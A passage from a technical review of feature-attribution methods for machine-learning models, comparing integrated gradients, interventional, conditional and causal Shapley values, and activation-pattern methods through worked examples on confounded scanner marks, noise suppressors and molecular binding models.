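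The ranking of methods also depends on the test. With ResNet-50, Murphy and Shrestha found that Blur Integrated Gradients was the best of eight methods at ranking pixels by absolute attribution, scoring 0.199 against 0.080 for the straight-line path. They also tested whether the summed attributions of random groups of pixels predicted how the output changed when those pixels were removed. There, Blur scored 0.003 and the straight-line path 0.020. Reveal-IG did well on both tests, scoring 0.196 and 0.080, although 0.080 is still low. Someone who wants to know which pixels matter might therefore prefer the blurred path, but these results give no reason to use it to find out whether those pixels raised or lowered the score.

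## The view that attributions should describe only the model

Better baselines and paths do not change what a network has learned. Suppose a network detects a lung disease partly from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. On one view, a good attribution method should give the mark credit, because an attribution describes the network and the network uses the mark. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls such attributions "true to the model". Attributions that are "true to the data" instead reflect correlations in the data, so they can give credit to a feature that the network ignores.

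Being true to the model is the right aim for someone who wants to check a model or challenge its decision. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to learn about the disease, and many people use attributions for that purpose.

### The inputs cause the output

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a causal argument for describing only the model. It distinguishes a feature of the world from the number entered into the computer for it. For example, a nurse can enter a temperature of 37 degrees for a patient with a fever, which changes the model's output but not the patient's temperature. Because the entered number causes the output, we can study an input's effect by setting it to a different value, without knowing the causal relations in the world, such as the disease causing the fever.

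This matters for methods that average over training data. To calculate a Shapley value, we repeatedly keep some features of the input, the set S, and fill in the remaining features R. There are two ways to do this:

- The interventional treatment fills in R from random training examples, whatever the kept values are. The result is E[F(x_S, X_R)].
- The conditional treatment uses only examples that match the kept values. The result is E[F(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].

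Suppose we keep a patient's height of two metres and have to fill in the weight. The interventional approach uses the weights of all patients, including very short ones. The conditional approach uses only the weights of patients who are two metres tall. This avoids impossible combinations, but it also gives height credit for the weight that usually comes with it.

Lundberg and Lee, who created the attribution software SHAP, defined its values with conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so the software approximated them with interventional averages. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages are the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to bring the software closer to the conditional averages made it worse.

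Integrated gradients is an interventional method, because a feature's slope does not depend on how strongly the feature correlates with the others. Expected gradients draws its baselines from the training data, but it does so independently of the input, so it is not conditional either.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a factory in one town causes a lung disease, and the scanner at the town's hospital leaves a mark on its images. The town is a confounder, and the mark is a confounded feature. Let x₁ be 1 if a scan shows a sign of the disease, and let x₂ be 1 if it has the mark. Half of the training scans come from patients with the disease and have both the sign and the mark. The other half come from healthy people and have neither.

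Now consider the models

F = a × x₁ + (1 − a) × x₂

For any number a, the output is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), so all these models fit the training data perfectly. The slopes are a and 1 − a everywhere, so integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1) gives attributions of (a, 1 − a). If a = 1, the sign gets the entire attribution, and if a = 0, the mark does. If a = 2, the sign gets 2 and the mark gets −1, even though the mark accompanied the disease in every training case.

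Each of these attributions describes its model correctly. We can check this with a scan from another hospital that shows the sign but has no mark. The output for that scan is a, so the model with a = 0 misses the disease and the model with a = 1 detects it. The training data contain no such scan, so they cannot determine a, but details of the training procedure may. For instance, a penalty on the squares of the weights favours a = 1/2, because a² + (1 − a)² is smallest there. The resulting attributions of (1/2, 1/2) would be due to the penalty rather than to anything the model had learned about the disease.

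*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) points out that variable importance in an inaccurate model need not reflect the process that generated the data. In the scanner example, the same is true even of a model that is perfectly accurate on data like its training data.

Keeping the path near the data does not help. The straight line consists of the points (α, α), which are faint signs with equally faint marks. If the training data included such scans for every α between 0 and 1, the whole path would lie on the training data, and every model would still output exactly α at each point. The data would determine that the two slopes sum to 1, but not the individual slopes, because a slope describes how the output changes when one feature changes alone, and in these data the two features always change together.

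The table compares integrated gradients with the two kinds of Shapley value at the input (1, 1). The Shapley values sum to 1/2 because they explain the difference from the average output, which is 1/2.

| Model | Integrated gradients | Interventional Shapley value | Conditional Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, uses only the sign | (1, 0) | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| a = 1/2, uses both equally | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
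| a = 0, uses only the mark | (0, 1) | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| a = 2, counts the mark against disease | (2, −1) | (1, −1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The conditional Shapley values are the same for every model. Once we know one feature, we know the other, so the conditional treatment only runs the model on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where all the models give the same output. Janzing and colleagues use the case a = 1 to show that this violates the dummy axiom, since x₂ gets 1/4 even though the model doesn't use it. In practice, a hospital checking whether its model depends on the scanner mark would get the same answer for a safe model and a useless one.

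The interventional Shapley value differs between the models because computing it involves running them on (1, 0) and (0, 1). A model moved to another hospital will receive such inputs, so its behaviour on them is worth knowing, though critics object that they never occur and that a complicated network may respond to them erratically. Conditional averages have technical problems too. Sundararajan and Najmi found them highly sensitive to sparse data, where few or no other examples share the kept values.

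### Does the purpose decide?

Janzing and colleagues compared interventional and conditional Shapley values on linear models, including 1,000 models trained on randomly chosen features from a set of smartphone measurements of human activity. The interventional values came closer to the correct attributions. However, Janzing and colleagues defined the correct attribution of a feature as its coefficient times its difference from the mean, which is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The experiment shows how far apart the two kinds of value are, but it could not have favoured the conditional ones.

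Chen and colleagues think neither treatment is right in general. They show how conditional attributions spread credit among correlated features. For F = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the interventional attributions are (1, 2, 3). If x₂ and x₃ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8 and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional attributions are (1, 2.4, 2.6).

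They also trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index still received conditional attributions because it correlates with the features in the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect bias, for example when a lender leaves out a sensitive feature but its model uses others that stand in for it. They add that a plain correlation analysis could find such stand-ins too.

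They then tried two practical tasks. In one, they trained a model on loan data to predict default and imagined that each applicant could set up to ten features to their average values, starting with those that had the largest attributions. The predicted risk fell much faster when the applicants followed the interventional attributions. As in the experiment by Janzing and colleagues, this result was guaranteed, because in a linear model these attributions are the changes in the model's output that the applicants would produce. The experiment is still a good argument for the view, because a rejected applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, and changing a feature that the model ignores would be a waste of effort.

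The other task was to find genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40 at random and simulated a response that depended only on those 40. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional ones. A researcher doing this task does not care which of several correlated genes the model picked.

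But Chen and colleagues also got this benefit by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated features during training. Interventional attributions for this model did about as well as conditional ones for the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So even in research, it may be better to train a suitable model and describe it accurately than to use the attribution method to make up for an unsuitable model. With either approach, a gene that merely correlates with a causal gene can also receive credit.

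Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanations, because most users want to explain the model itself. Researchers have not settled on this view. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and does not consider the interventional one.

### Sixteen rules for molecules

An early chemistry study shows how an attribution can describe a model accurately even when the model is wrong about the world. Drug researchers use neural networks to predict which small molecules will bind to a given protein, and they would also like to know which parts of a molecule cause the binding. In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (2019), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues tested whether integrated gradients, which Taly co-invented, could find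 these parts.

Nobody knows the full binding rule for a real protein, so the researchers made up 16 rules. Each rule combined up to four chemical groups, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine". They applied the rules to real molecules from the Zinc database and labelled the molecules that satisfied a rule as binding. To keep the groups in a rule from correlating, they included 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent groups. They held out about a tenth of the molecules for testing and trained two kinds of network on the rest.

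The researchers used an empty molecule, with all features set to zero, as the baseline. This baseline was not neutral for the networks, so they trained the networks to output 0.5 for it. Two thirds of every training batch consisted of copies of the empty molecule, half labelled as binding and half as not binding. The researchers used 90 steps for the integral. The networks took information about both single atoms and pairs of atoms as input, so the researchers divided each pair's attribution equally between its two atoms.

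They reported two scores:

- The model AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen binding molecule gets a higher output than a randomly chosen non-binding one.
- The attribution AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen atom from the groups in the rule gets a higher attribution than a randomly chosen other atom of the same molecule. For groups that have to be absent, they reversed the signs. If a rule allowed several correct answers, they counted the best match.

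For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives results for six of the rules from an earlier version of the study, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018).

| Rule | Graph convolution: model | Graph convolution: attribution | Message passing: model | Message passing: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No primary amine | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
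| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Fluoride, unbranched alkane, and either a primary amine or no alcohol | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Unbranched alkane, primary amine and carbonyl, but no ether | 0.996 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The model AUC was at least 0.94 for all 16 rules. The attribution AUC was close to 1 for rules about a single group, but generally fell as the rules became more complicated. Either the attributions were wrong, or the networks had learned something other than the rules.

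McCloskey and colleagues looked at molecules that the network classified correctly but whose attributions fell on the wrong atoms. They made small changes to those atoms, which should not have affected the classification. One molecule satisfied the rule "primary amine, ether and phenyl" and had an output of 0.97, but some of the attribution was on ring atoms outside the rule. They altered those atoms and put an extra carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the output fell to 0.20. In another molecule, attribution was wrongly placed on the carbon of a carbonyl group. Changing that group's double bond to a single bond lowered the output from 0.97 to 0.018, although the molecule still satisfied its rule.

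They found at least one such molecule for every rule without a high attribution AUC, and concluded that the attributions were right and the networks wrong. Zinc contains only some of the possible molecules, so some fragments correlate with a rule without being part of it. A network can use these fragments, like the scanner mark, and do well on test molecules from the same database.

This is good evidence that the networks had faults and that attributions helped to find them, but weaker evidence that every misplaced attribution reflects a fault. McCloskey and colleagues inspected a few molecules by hand and assumed that integrated gradients describes the network faithfully. The method itself could lower the score. If a network computes an "and" rule as the minimum of two signals, one for each group, the smaller signal can receive the whole attribution, as in the min(x₁, x₂) example. The other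 group then gets nothing, even though the network has learned the rule correctly. This could affect the rules with several groups, where the scores were low.

For a larger test in the 2019 version, the researchers added or removed up to two atoms or bonds in each test molecule in nearly every chemically valid way, which produced about 5,000 times as many molecules. Model AUC fell for almost all rules, but usually only slightly. Molecules that fooled the networks were therefore probably rare for most rules, and following the misplaced attributions was an efficient way to find them.

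McCloskey and colleagues also tested a rule that chemists might propose for a real protein, ADRB2. The rule required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged amine. They applied it to label molecules from DUD-E, a widely used collection of binding and non-binding molecules. The model AUC was 1.0, but the attribution AUC was 0.11, far worse than chance. Only the charged amine consistently received high attributions. When the researchers changed a molecule so that it broke the rule, the model's output fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

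They recommend this procedure as a test before anyone draws chemical conclusions from a network. Researchers should label the molecules according to the rule they suspect, train a network on those labels and check whether the attributions recover the rule. If the attributions do not recover it, the data are probably too biased for that network to learn the rule. Passing the test would not show that the suspected rule is the real one.

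### Later work on binding models

Other researchers found similar problems with simpler models. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) tested models that receive a molecule as a "fingerprint", a list of numbers that encodes its fragments. Logistic regression and random forests were very accurate on made-up rules, but their attributions often missed the atoms that mattered. Changing the misattributed atoms by hand again produced molecules that fooled the models.

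Datasets with real binding labels can be biased too. *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance* (Chen, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) describes several sources of bias in the collection that McCloskey and colleagues used for ADRB2. According to *ToxBench* (2025), models that receive only the molecule or only the protein do surprisingly well at predicting how strongly the two bind. Such models cannot learn how the molecule fits the protein, so they must be using other regularities in the data.

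Current models still have this weakness. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) examined how the accuracy of binding models depends on how well studied the protein's family is. For Nesso-1, a recent model, the correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.45 higher for families with more than 300 known structures than for proteins without known relatives. A simple random forest that was not trained on the family in question showed no such advantage for well-studied families. It did better than Nesso-1 on families with at most five known structures, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.32.

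Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also trained a model that saw only the protein. It reached a correlation of about 0.64 when they split the data at random, but only 0.25 to 0.33 when they kept whole families out of training. On a standard benchmark, molecular weight alone gave a correlation of 0.44, matching or beating many published models, though the best reached 0.73. They caution that well-studied families may differ in other ways, so the results do not prove that the models memorised them.

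None of these comparisons used integrated gradients, so they do not show whether attributions would have revealed the problem. A map of attributions over a molecule's atoms could easily miss the problem. If a network relies on the protein's family, much of the credit belongs to the protein. If it relies on the molecule's weight, the credit may be spread over nearly all the atoms, so that no single fragment stands out.

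### Is it a misuse to read attributions as facts?

The main objection to this view is that people seldom want to know only about the model. A doctor who sees a highlighted region in a scan will probably take it to be diseased, and a chemist will take a highlighted atom to be important for binding. Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026) even titled their study *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*. They applied integrated gradients and three related methods to networks that predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins. The methods agreed only modestly, but in one group of drugs up to 76% of the atoms they agreed on lay within 2 ångströms of the protein's binding pocket.

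Mahindran and colleagues compared the atoms with measured three-dimensional structures, which supports the chemical claim in a way that the attributions alone could not. But an atom can touch the protein without contributing much to the binding. The team also calculated attributions only for the drug's atoms, and chose their type of network by its results on a random split, which can give a network a high score for recognising protein families.

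Defenders of the view reply that reading attributions as facts about the world is a misuse. McCloskey and colleagues say that an attribution method should be faithful to the model's behaviour, not to what a human analyst expects. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* explains that attributions can reveal only the patterns the model found. Google Cloud's documentation adds elsewhere that a strong attribution does not mean the feature is related to the target, nor does a weak one mean it is unrelated. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, warns against using explanations of a model to decide what to change in the world. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, by Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), lists unjustified causal interpretation among the common mistakes.

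The reply is correct but limited. If a network relies on the scanner mark, a method that gave the mark no credit would hide the fault from the people who could fix it. Giving no credit to suppressors would also hide part of what the model uses. An attribution method cannot both report everything a model uses and highlight only what matters in the world, unless the model uses only what matters.

However, calling it a misuse does not help users get the facts they wanted. Attributions of (0.3, 0.7) in the scanner example do not show which feature is the sign of disease and which is the mark. A radiologist who recognises the mark can conclude that the model is unsafe to use elsewhere. A chemist looking at an unfamiliar fragment often has no such knowledge, and may need to make the altered molecule and test whether it binds.

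## The view that an important feature must be related to the target

The chemist with the unfamiliar fragment would do better with a method that highlighted only features related to binding. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their colleagues think a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, meaning that knowing its value helps predict the target. Integrated gradients fails this requirement because it also gives credit to suppressors. The requirement makes sense for people who want to learn about the world, but it accepts confounded features and, taken literally, rejects features that matter only in combination.

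### Why association?

The criterion comes from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). It can be written as

xⱼ is important ⇒ xⱼ and the target y are not independent

The criterion applies only to features given nonzero importance, so a feature associated with the target may still get zero. A method that gave zero to every feature would therefore pass, which is why Haufe and colleagues call the criterion necessary but not sufficient.

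The argument for this view is based on how people use attributions. In quality control, a radiologist who sees a high attribution on tissue known to be unrelated to cancer may reject the model, although the model may be using that tissue to cancel noise. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be favouring one sex or removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature, and the attribution looks the same in both cases. In scientific discovery, researchers use attributions to choose which hypotheses to test, and a high attribution on a suppressor would lead them to investigate a feature that has nothing to do with the disease they are studying.

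The argument began in brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagined a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. Large weights can fall on regions not involved in the brain function concerned, so the surgeon could cut in the wrong place.

### How a suppressor gets credit

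Suppose one electrode records a brain signal z, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, plus noise n from the heartbeat. A second electrode records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = z + n, x₂ = n

Suppose x₁ is the target z plus noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The noise is independent of z and averages zero. The model F = x₁ − x₂ predicts z perfectly because the noise cancels. x₂ is a suppressor because it improves the prediction when combined with x₁ but doesn't help predict z on its own.

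If z = 1 and n = 2, the input is (3, 2). The slopes of F are 1 and −1 everywhere, so integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (3, −2). They sum to 1, as completeness requires, but x₂ gets −2 even though it carries no information about the target. If n = −2 instead, the input is (−1, −2) and the attributions are (−1, 2). The heartbeat now seems to be the whole reason for the correct prediction, and the electrode with the brain signal seems to count against it.

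The same happens in any linear model F = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The slope for feature j is the constant wⱼ, so we can take it out of the integral:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ wⱼ dα = wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

No choice of path changes this. Expected gradients only replaces x′ⱼ with the feature's mean, so a suppressor with a nonzero weight still gets a nonzero attribution unless its value equals that mean. In the example both means are 0, so expected gradients also gives (3, −2).

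A different baseline can help, but only if it is the right one:

| Baseline | Attributions for noise 2 | Attributions for noise −2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), or the average over training data | (3, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Closest point on the decision boundary | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Same noise, opposite signal | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The baseline in the last row is like the healthy version of the same patient in the work on medical images. It gives the suppressor x₂ zero attribution because x₂ has the same value in the input and the baseline. But constructing this baseline requires knowing that the heartbeat would have been the same if the brain signal had been different, which cannot be determined from the model.

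Conditional Shapley values do not solve the problem either. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, they are about (0.82, 0.18) at the input (3, 2).

### The Gaussian case

Few real suppressors cancel noise perfectly. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, by Wilming, Kieslich, Clark and Haufe, covers imperfect ones. The target z is again 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

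x₁ = z + η₁, x₂ = η₂

where η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed noise with mean 0, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. The best guess of η₁ from x₂ is c(s₁/s₂)x₂, and the best classifier subtracts this guess from x₁. Scaled so that its weights have length 1, it is

F = α(x₁ − c(s₁/s₂)x₂), with α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

For example, if both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 84% of the time. Adding x₂ raises this to 95%, although a classifier that uses only x₂ is right just half the time.

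Since F is linear, the attributions follow from the formula above:

IG₁ = α(x₁ − x₁′), IG₂ = −αc(s₁/s₂)(x₂ − x₂′)

The suppressor gets a nonzero attribution whenever the noise is correlated and x₂ differs from its baseline value, x₂′. The paper prints a different expression, with (x₂² − x₂′²)/2 in place of x₂ − x₂′. This is wrong because the slope of a linear model is constant, so the integral produces no squares. The printed version would also give the same attribution for x₂ = 2 and x₂ = −2 with a baseline of 0. The paper's conclusion still holds after the correction, but it requires the input and the baseline to differ in x₂, not just in any feature.

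Keeping only the highest-ranked features does not filter out suppressors. In one example by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, the first of two channels correlated at 0.83 with the experimental condition and the second had practically no correlation with it, yet the best linear classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first.

Removal tests do not detect the problem either. In the perfect model, deleting x₂ leaves z + n, so the predictions get worse and the test counts x₂ as important. A method that highlights suppressors can therefore score well on these tests.

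### Activation patterns

The remedy that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose is to turn the model around. A classifier is a backward model, which works back from the measurements to the signal. A forward model describes how the signal produced the measurements, and its coefficients show where the signal is present. For a linear model with one output, these coefficients are proportional to the activation pattern

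aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, F(x))

or a = Σw in matrix form, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and w the list of weights. In the heartbeat example, F(x) = z, so a₁ = Cov(z + n, z) = 1 and a₂ = Cov(n, z) = 0. In the Gaussian case the pattern is also zero for x₂:

a₂ = α × cs₁s₂ − αc(s₁/s₂) × s₂² = 0

The covariance is with the model's output rather than the true target. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* makes this distinction for a model that predicts people's age from connections in the brain. The distinction matters when a model cancels noise only partly. For F = x₁ − ½x₂, the pattern of x₂ is half the variance of the noise, because the output still contains half the noise. So a suppressor's pattern is exactly zero only if the model cancels the noise completely, which a model trained with a penalty on large weights may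 not do.

An activation pattern also describes a whole data set and cannot explain why one patient got a particular prediction.

### Pattern-guided integrated gradients

Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, combine patterns with attributions for single inputs. They build on PatternAttribution, an earlier method by Kindermans and colleagues that multiplies the weights in each layer by patterns learned from data before computing the gradient. Schwarzenberg and Castle average these modified gradients along the straight line:

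PGIGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂⁽ᵖ⁾F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

where ∂⁽ᵖ⁾ stands for the gradient with the patterns in place. For a linear model this equals pⱼ × IGⱼ(x), where pⱼ is the activation pattern scaled so that the products wⱼpⱼ sum to 1.

They tested the combined method on a small network with a flat stretch and a suppressor. Integrated gradients handled the flat stretch correctly but gave credit to the suppressor. PatternAttribution gave no credit to the suppressor, but it also gave none on the flat stretch, where the gradient is zero. The combined method handled both correctly.

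In the heartbeat example the pattern is (1, 0), so the attributions change from (3, −2) to (3, 0). Completeness fails because they now sum to 3, although the output rose by only 1. Of that 3, 1 comes from the brain signal and 2 from the heartbeat, because the method removes the attribution to x₂ that cancelled the heartbeat but leaves the heartbeat in x₁. If the heartbeat noise is −2, the result is (−1, 0), which suggests that the only informative feature lowered the score when it actually raised it. The method therefore identifies the right feature here but can give it an attribution of the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

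Schwarzenberg and Castle also ran a removal test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing up to 100 patches per image, starting with those with the highest attributions. The network's confidence fell faster with their method than with nine others, including expected gradients. This provides little evidence about suppressors, because nobody knows which pixels of the photographs are suppressors, and methods score better on removal tests when they highlight them.

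### Extensions to non-linear models

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends activation patterns to models that add up one curve per feature. Its method, PatternGAM, either takes the covariance between each curve's value and the model's total score or rescales each curve by fitting it on its own. A suppressor's curve then becomes flat. In hospital records, Clark and colleagues found a feature that was not informative about mortality, although its curve in the ordinary model suggested an effect.

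For models of any kind, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose PatternLocal:

1. Fit a linear model with weights w to the network's behaviour near the input.
2. Apply this linear model to the training examples, giving more weight to those close to the input.
3. Take the weighted covariance of each feature with the linear model's output, and divide it by the variance of that output plus a small constant.

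They illustrate it with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The target is the sign of s₁ × s₂, so the model F = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) is perfect and x₃ is a suppressor. With s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 2, the input is (3, 0, 2), and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (3, 0, −1). The slopes of F at any input are (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), and the covariance of x₃ with the local linear model is

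Var(d) × (s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂)) = 0

This proof uses covariances over the whole data set, so the zero is exact only if the neighbourhood in step 2 is very wide. In a very small neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated and the result approaches the ordinary slopes, including the suppressor's nonzero slope.

The example also shows a problem with the criterion. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is associated with the target, because the sign of s₁ × s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever value either feature takes. Applied one feature at a time, the criterion would rule out crediting any of the three features. PatternLocal sensibly credits x₁ and x₂, but doing so violates the criterion that motivated the method. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that examining features one at a time is not enough, because some information exists only in combinations of features.

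Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with integrated gradients and other methods on artificial 64-by-64-pixel images, in which geometric shapes determined the class and smoothed background noise created suppressors. PatternLocal clearly performed best when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes could move and rotate amid smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than simple edge detectors. They counted only the pixels of the shapes as correct, so a method that accurately reported the network's use of the background would lose points. They also tuned every method's settings against known answers, which nobody has for real data. PatternLocal needs training examples near the input and images that line up with each other, as standard medical scans do but casual photographs don't.

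### But the model does use the suppressor

Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that −2 is the correct attribution for x₂. If the second electrode comes loose and reads 0, the model's output rises from 1 to 3, so the reading of 2 lowered the output by 2 compared with a reading of 0.

Haufe and colleagues reply that such examples make it unclear what "using a feature" means, because the output of a perfect model is statistically independent of the suppressor. If the heartbeat gets stronger and n rises from 2 to 5, the input becomes (6, 5) and the output is still 1. Both sides are right, because they consider different changes. The loose electrode changes only one of the model's inputs, while the stronger heartbeat is a change in the world that alters both. The −2 is what an engineer needs to decide whether the second electrode can be removed, and the zero is what a neuroscientist needs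 to find where the brain signal comes from.

Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, and that no single explanation can serve everyone. This weakens the claim that giving credit to a suppressor is a mistake, because it is a mistake only when someone reads the credit as a sign of association. But people do read attributions that way, and nothing in the attributions (3, −2) indicates that this reading is wrong.

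How often this misleads people depends on the data. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, added artificial signals to recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain and trained linear classifiers to detect them. Electrodes without a signal seldom ranked among the ten highest, and the errors occurred mainly when the signal was weak compared with the noise. The results cover only the weights of linear models in one patient, but they suggest that suppressors are more likely to mislead in noisy data. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda add that it is not easy to tell whether a real data set is one in which such errors are rare.

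### Confounded features pass the test

The criterion excludes features that are unrelated to the target, but it does not exclude confounded features, because they are related to it. Ice-cream sales predict burglaries and the scanner mark predicts the lung disease, so both features may count as important.

Activation patterns make the scanner problem harder to detect. The scanner models all give the same outputs on the training data, so the covariance of each feature with the output is 1/4 whether a model uses only the mark or doesn't use it at all. Integrated gradients distinguishes these two cases, so a hospital that wants to know whether its model depends on the mark should not replace integrated gradients attributions with activation patterns.

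Haufe and colleagues recognise that a feature's association with the target cannot show whether the feature is confounded, because confounding depends on how the data were generated. Members of the group have since tested attributions on photographs with watermarks and proposed criteria that use a causal graph.

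## The view that attributions should follow causes

Other researchers use a causal graph to decide how to assign credit to features. They argue that when people use attributions to learn about the world, credit should go to upstream causes rather than to whichever features the model uses. For example, proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off, but a network that recognises a cell's state may rely mainly on the genes they control. Integrated gradients then ranks those genes highest, although a biologist wants to know which transcription factors switched them on.

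Making attributions follow causes is a sensible aim for biology, and a version of integrated gradients built to do this finds known regulators. But the user has to supply the causal graph, and the method does little about unmeasured confounders, which are the ones users most need help with.

### Causal Shapley values

The idea was first developed for Shapley values. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues trained a model to predict bike rentals in Washington. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December 2012, when the temperature on both days was about 13 degrees. Interventional Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, attributing them mostly to temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December, so Heskes and colleagues wanted the season to get credit for the temperatures it usually brings.

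The interventional treatment described earlier changes only the number entered into the computer. Heskes and colleagues instead imagine changing the feature in the world, so that its effects change too. When the features in a set S have their input values, the model's expected output is

v(S) = E[F(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where "do" means that we force the features in S to these values. Features downstream of S respond, but features upstream do not.

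Suppose x₂ = 2x₁ + r, where x₁ and the residual r are independent and average zero. The model is F = x₂, so it ignores x₁. At the input (1, 3), the two orders of setting the features give different attributions:

- If we set x₁ to 1 first, the expected value of x₂ rises from 0 to 2. Setting x₂ to 3 then adds 1. The attributions are (2, 1).
- If we set x₂ to 3 first, the output rises to 3 at once, and setting x₁ adds nothing. The attributions are (0, 3).

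The causal Shapley value is the average over all orders, (1, 2). An asymmetric version uses only orders in which causes come before their effects and gives (2, 1). The interventional Shapley value is (0, 3).

Heskes and colleagues mention evidence that people tend to blame the root cause when events follow one another in time, which favours (2, 1). But the asymmetric version is unstable. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If we declare that x₁ influences x₂ with a strength of zero, the asymmetric attributions jump to 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, although the data and the model are unchanged.

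Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to both versions in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. They think it makes little sense to force an effect to its observed value while its cause is still unset, as the symmetric version does. The asymmetric version avoids this but gives a cause no credit for what it achieves in combination with its effects. They propose dividing the credit among the arrows of the graph rather than the features. People who agree on the graph can therefore still disagree about the attributions.

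### Causal Integrated Gradients

Exact Shapley values take far too long to compute for thousands of genes. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, therefore build the causal graph into integrated gradients:

1. Draw a causal graph of the input features, without cycles. The features with arrows into feature i are its parents, and those it has arrows to are its children.
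2. For each feature with parents, train a surrogate sᵢ, which is a small model that predicts the feature from its parents.
3. Move along the straight line from the baseline to the input. At each point, compute the residual hᵢ, which is the feature's value minus the surrogate's prediction.
4. Give each feature credit for the change in its own residual. This is the direct term.
5. Give each feature credit for the changes it causes in its children. This is the indirect term.

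The attribution of feature i is the sum of the two terms:

Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ × dhᵢ/dα dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ × ∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) dα

where j runs over the children of i. A feature without parents has no surrogate, so its residual is its whole value.

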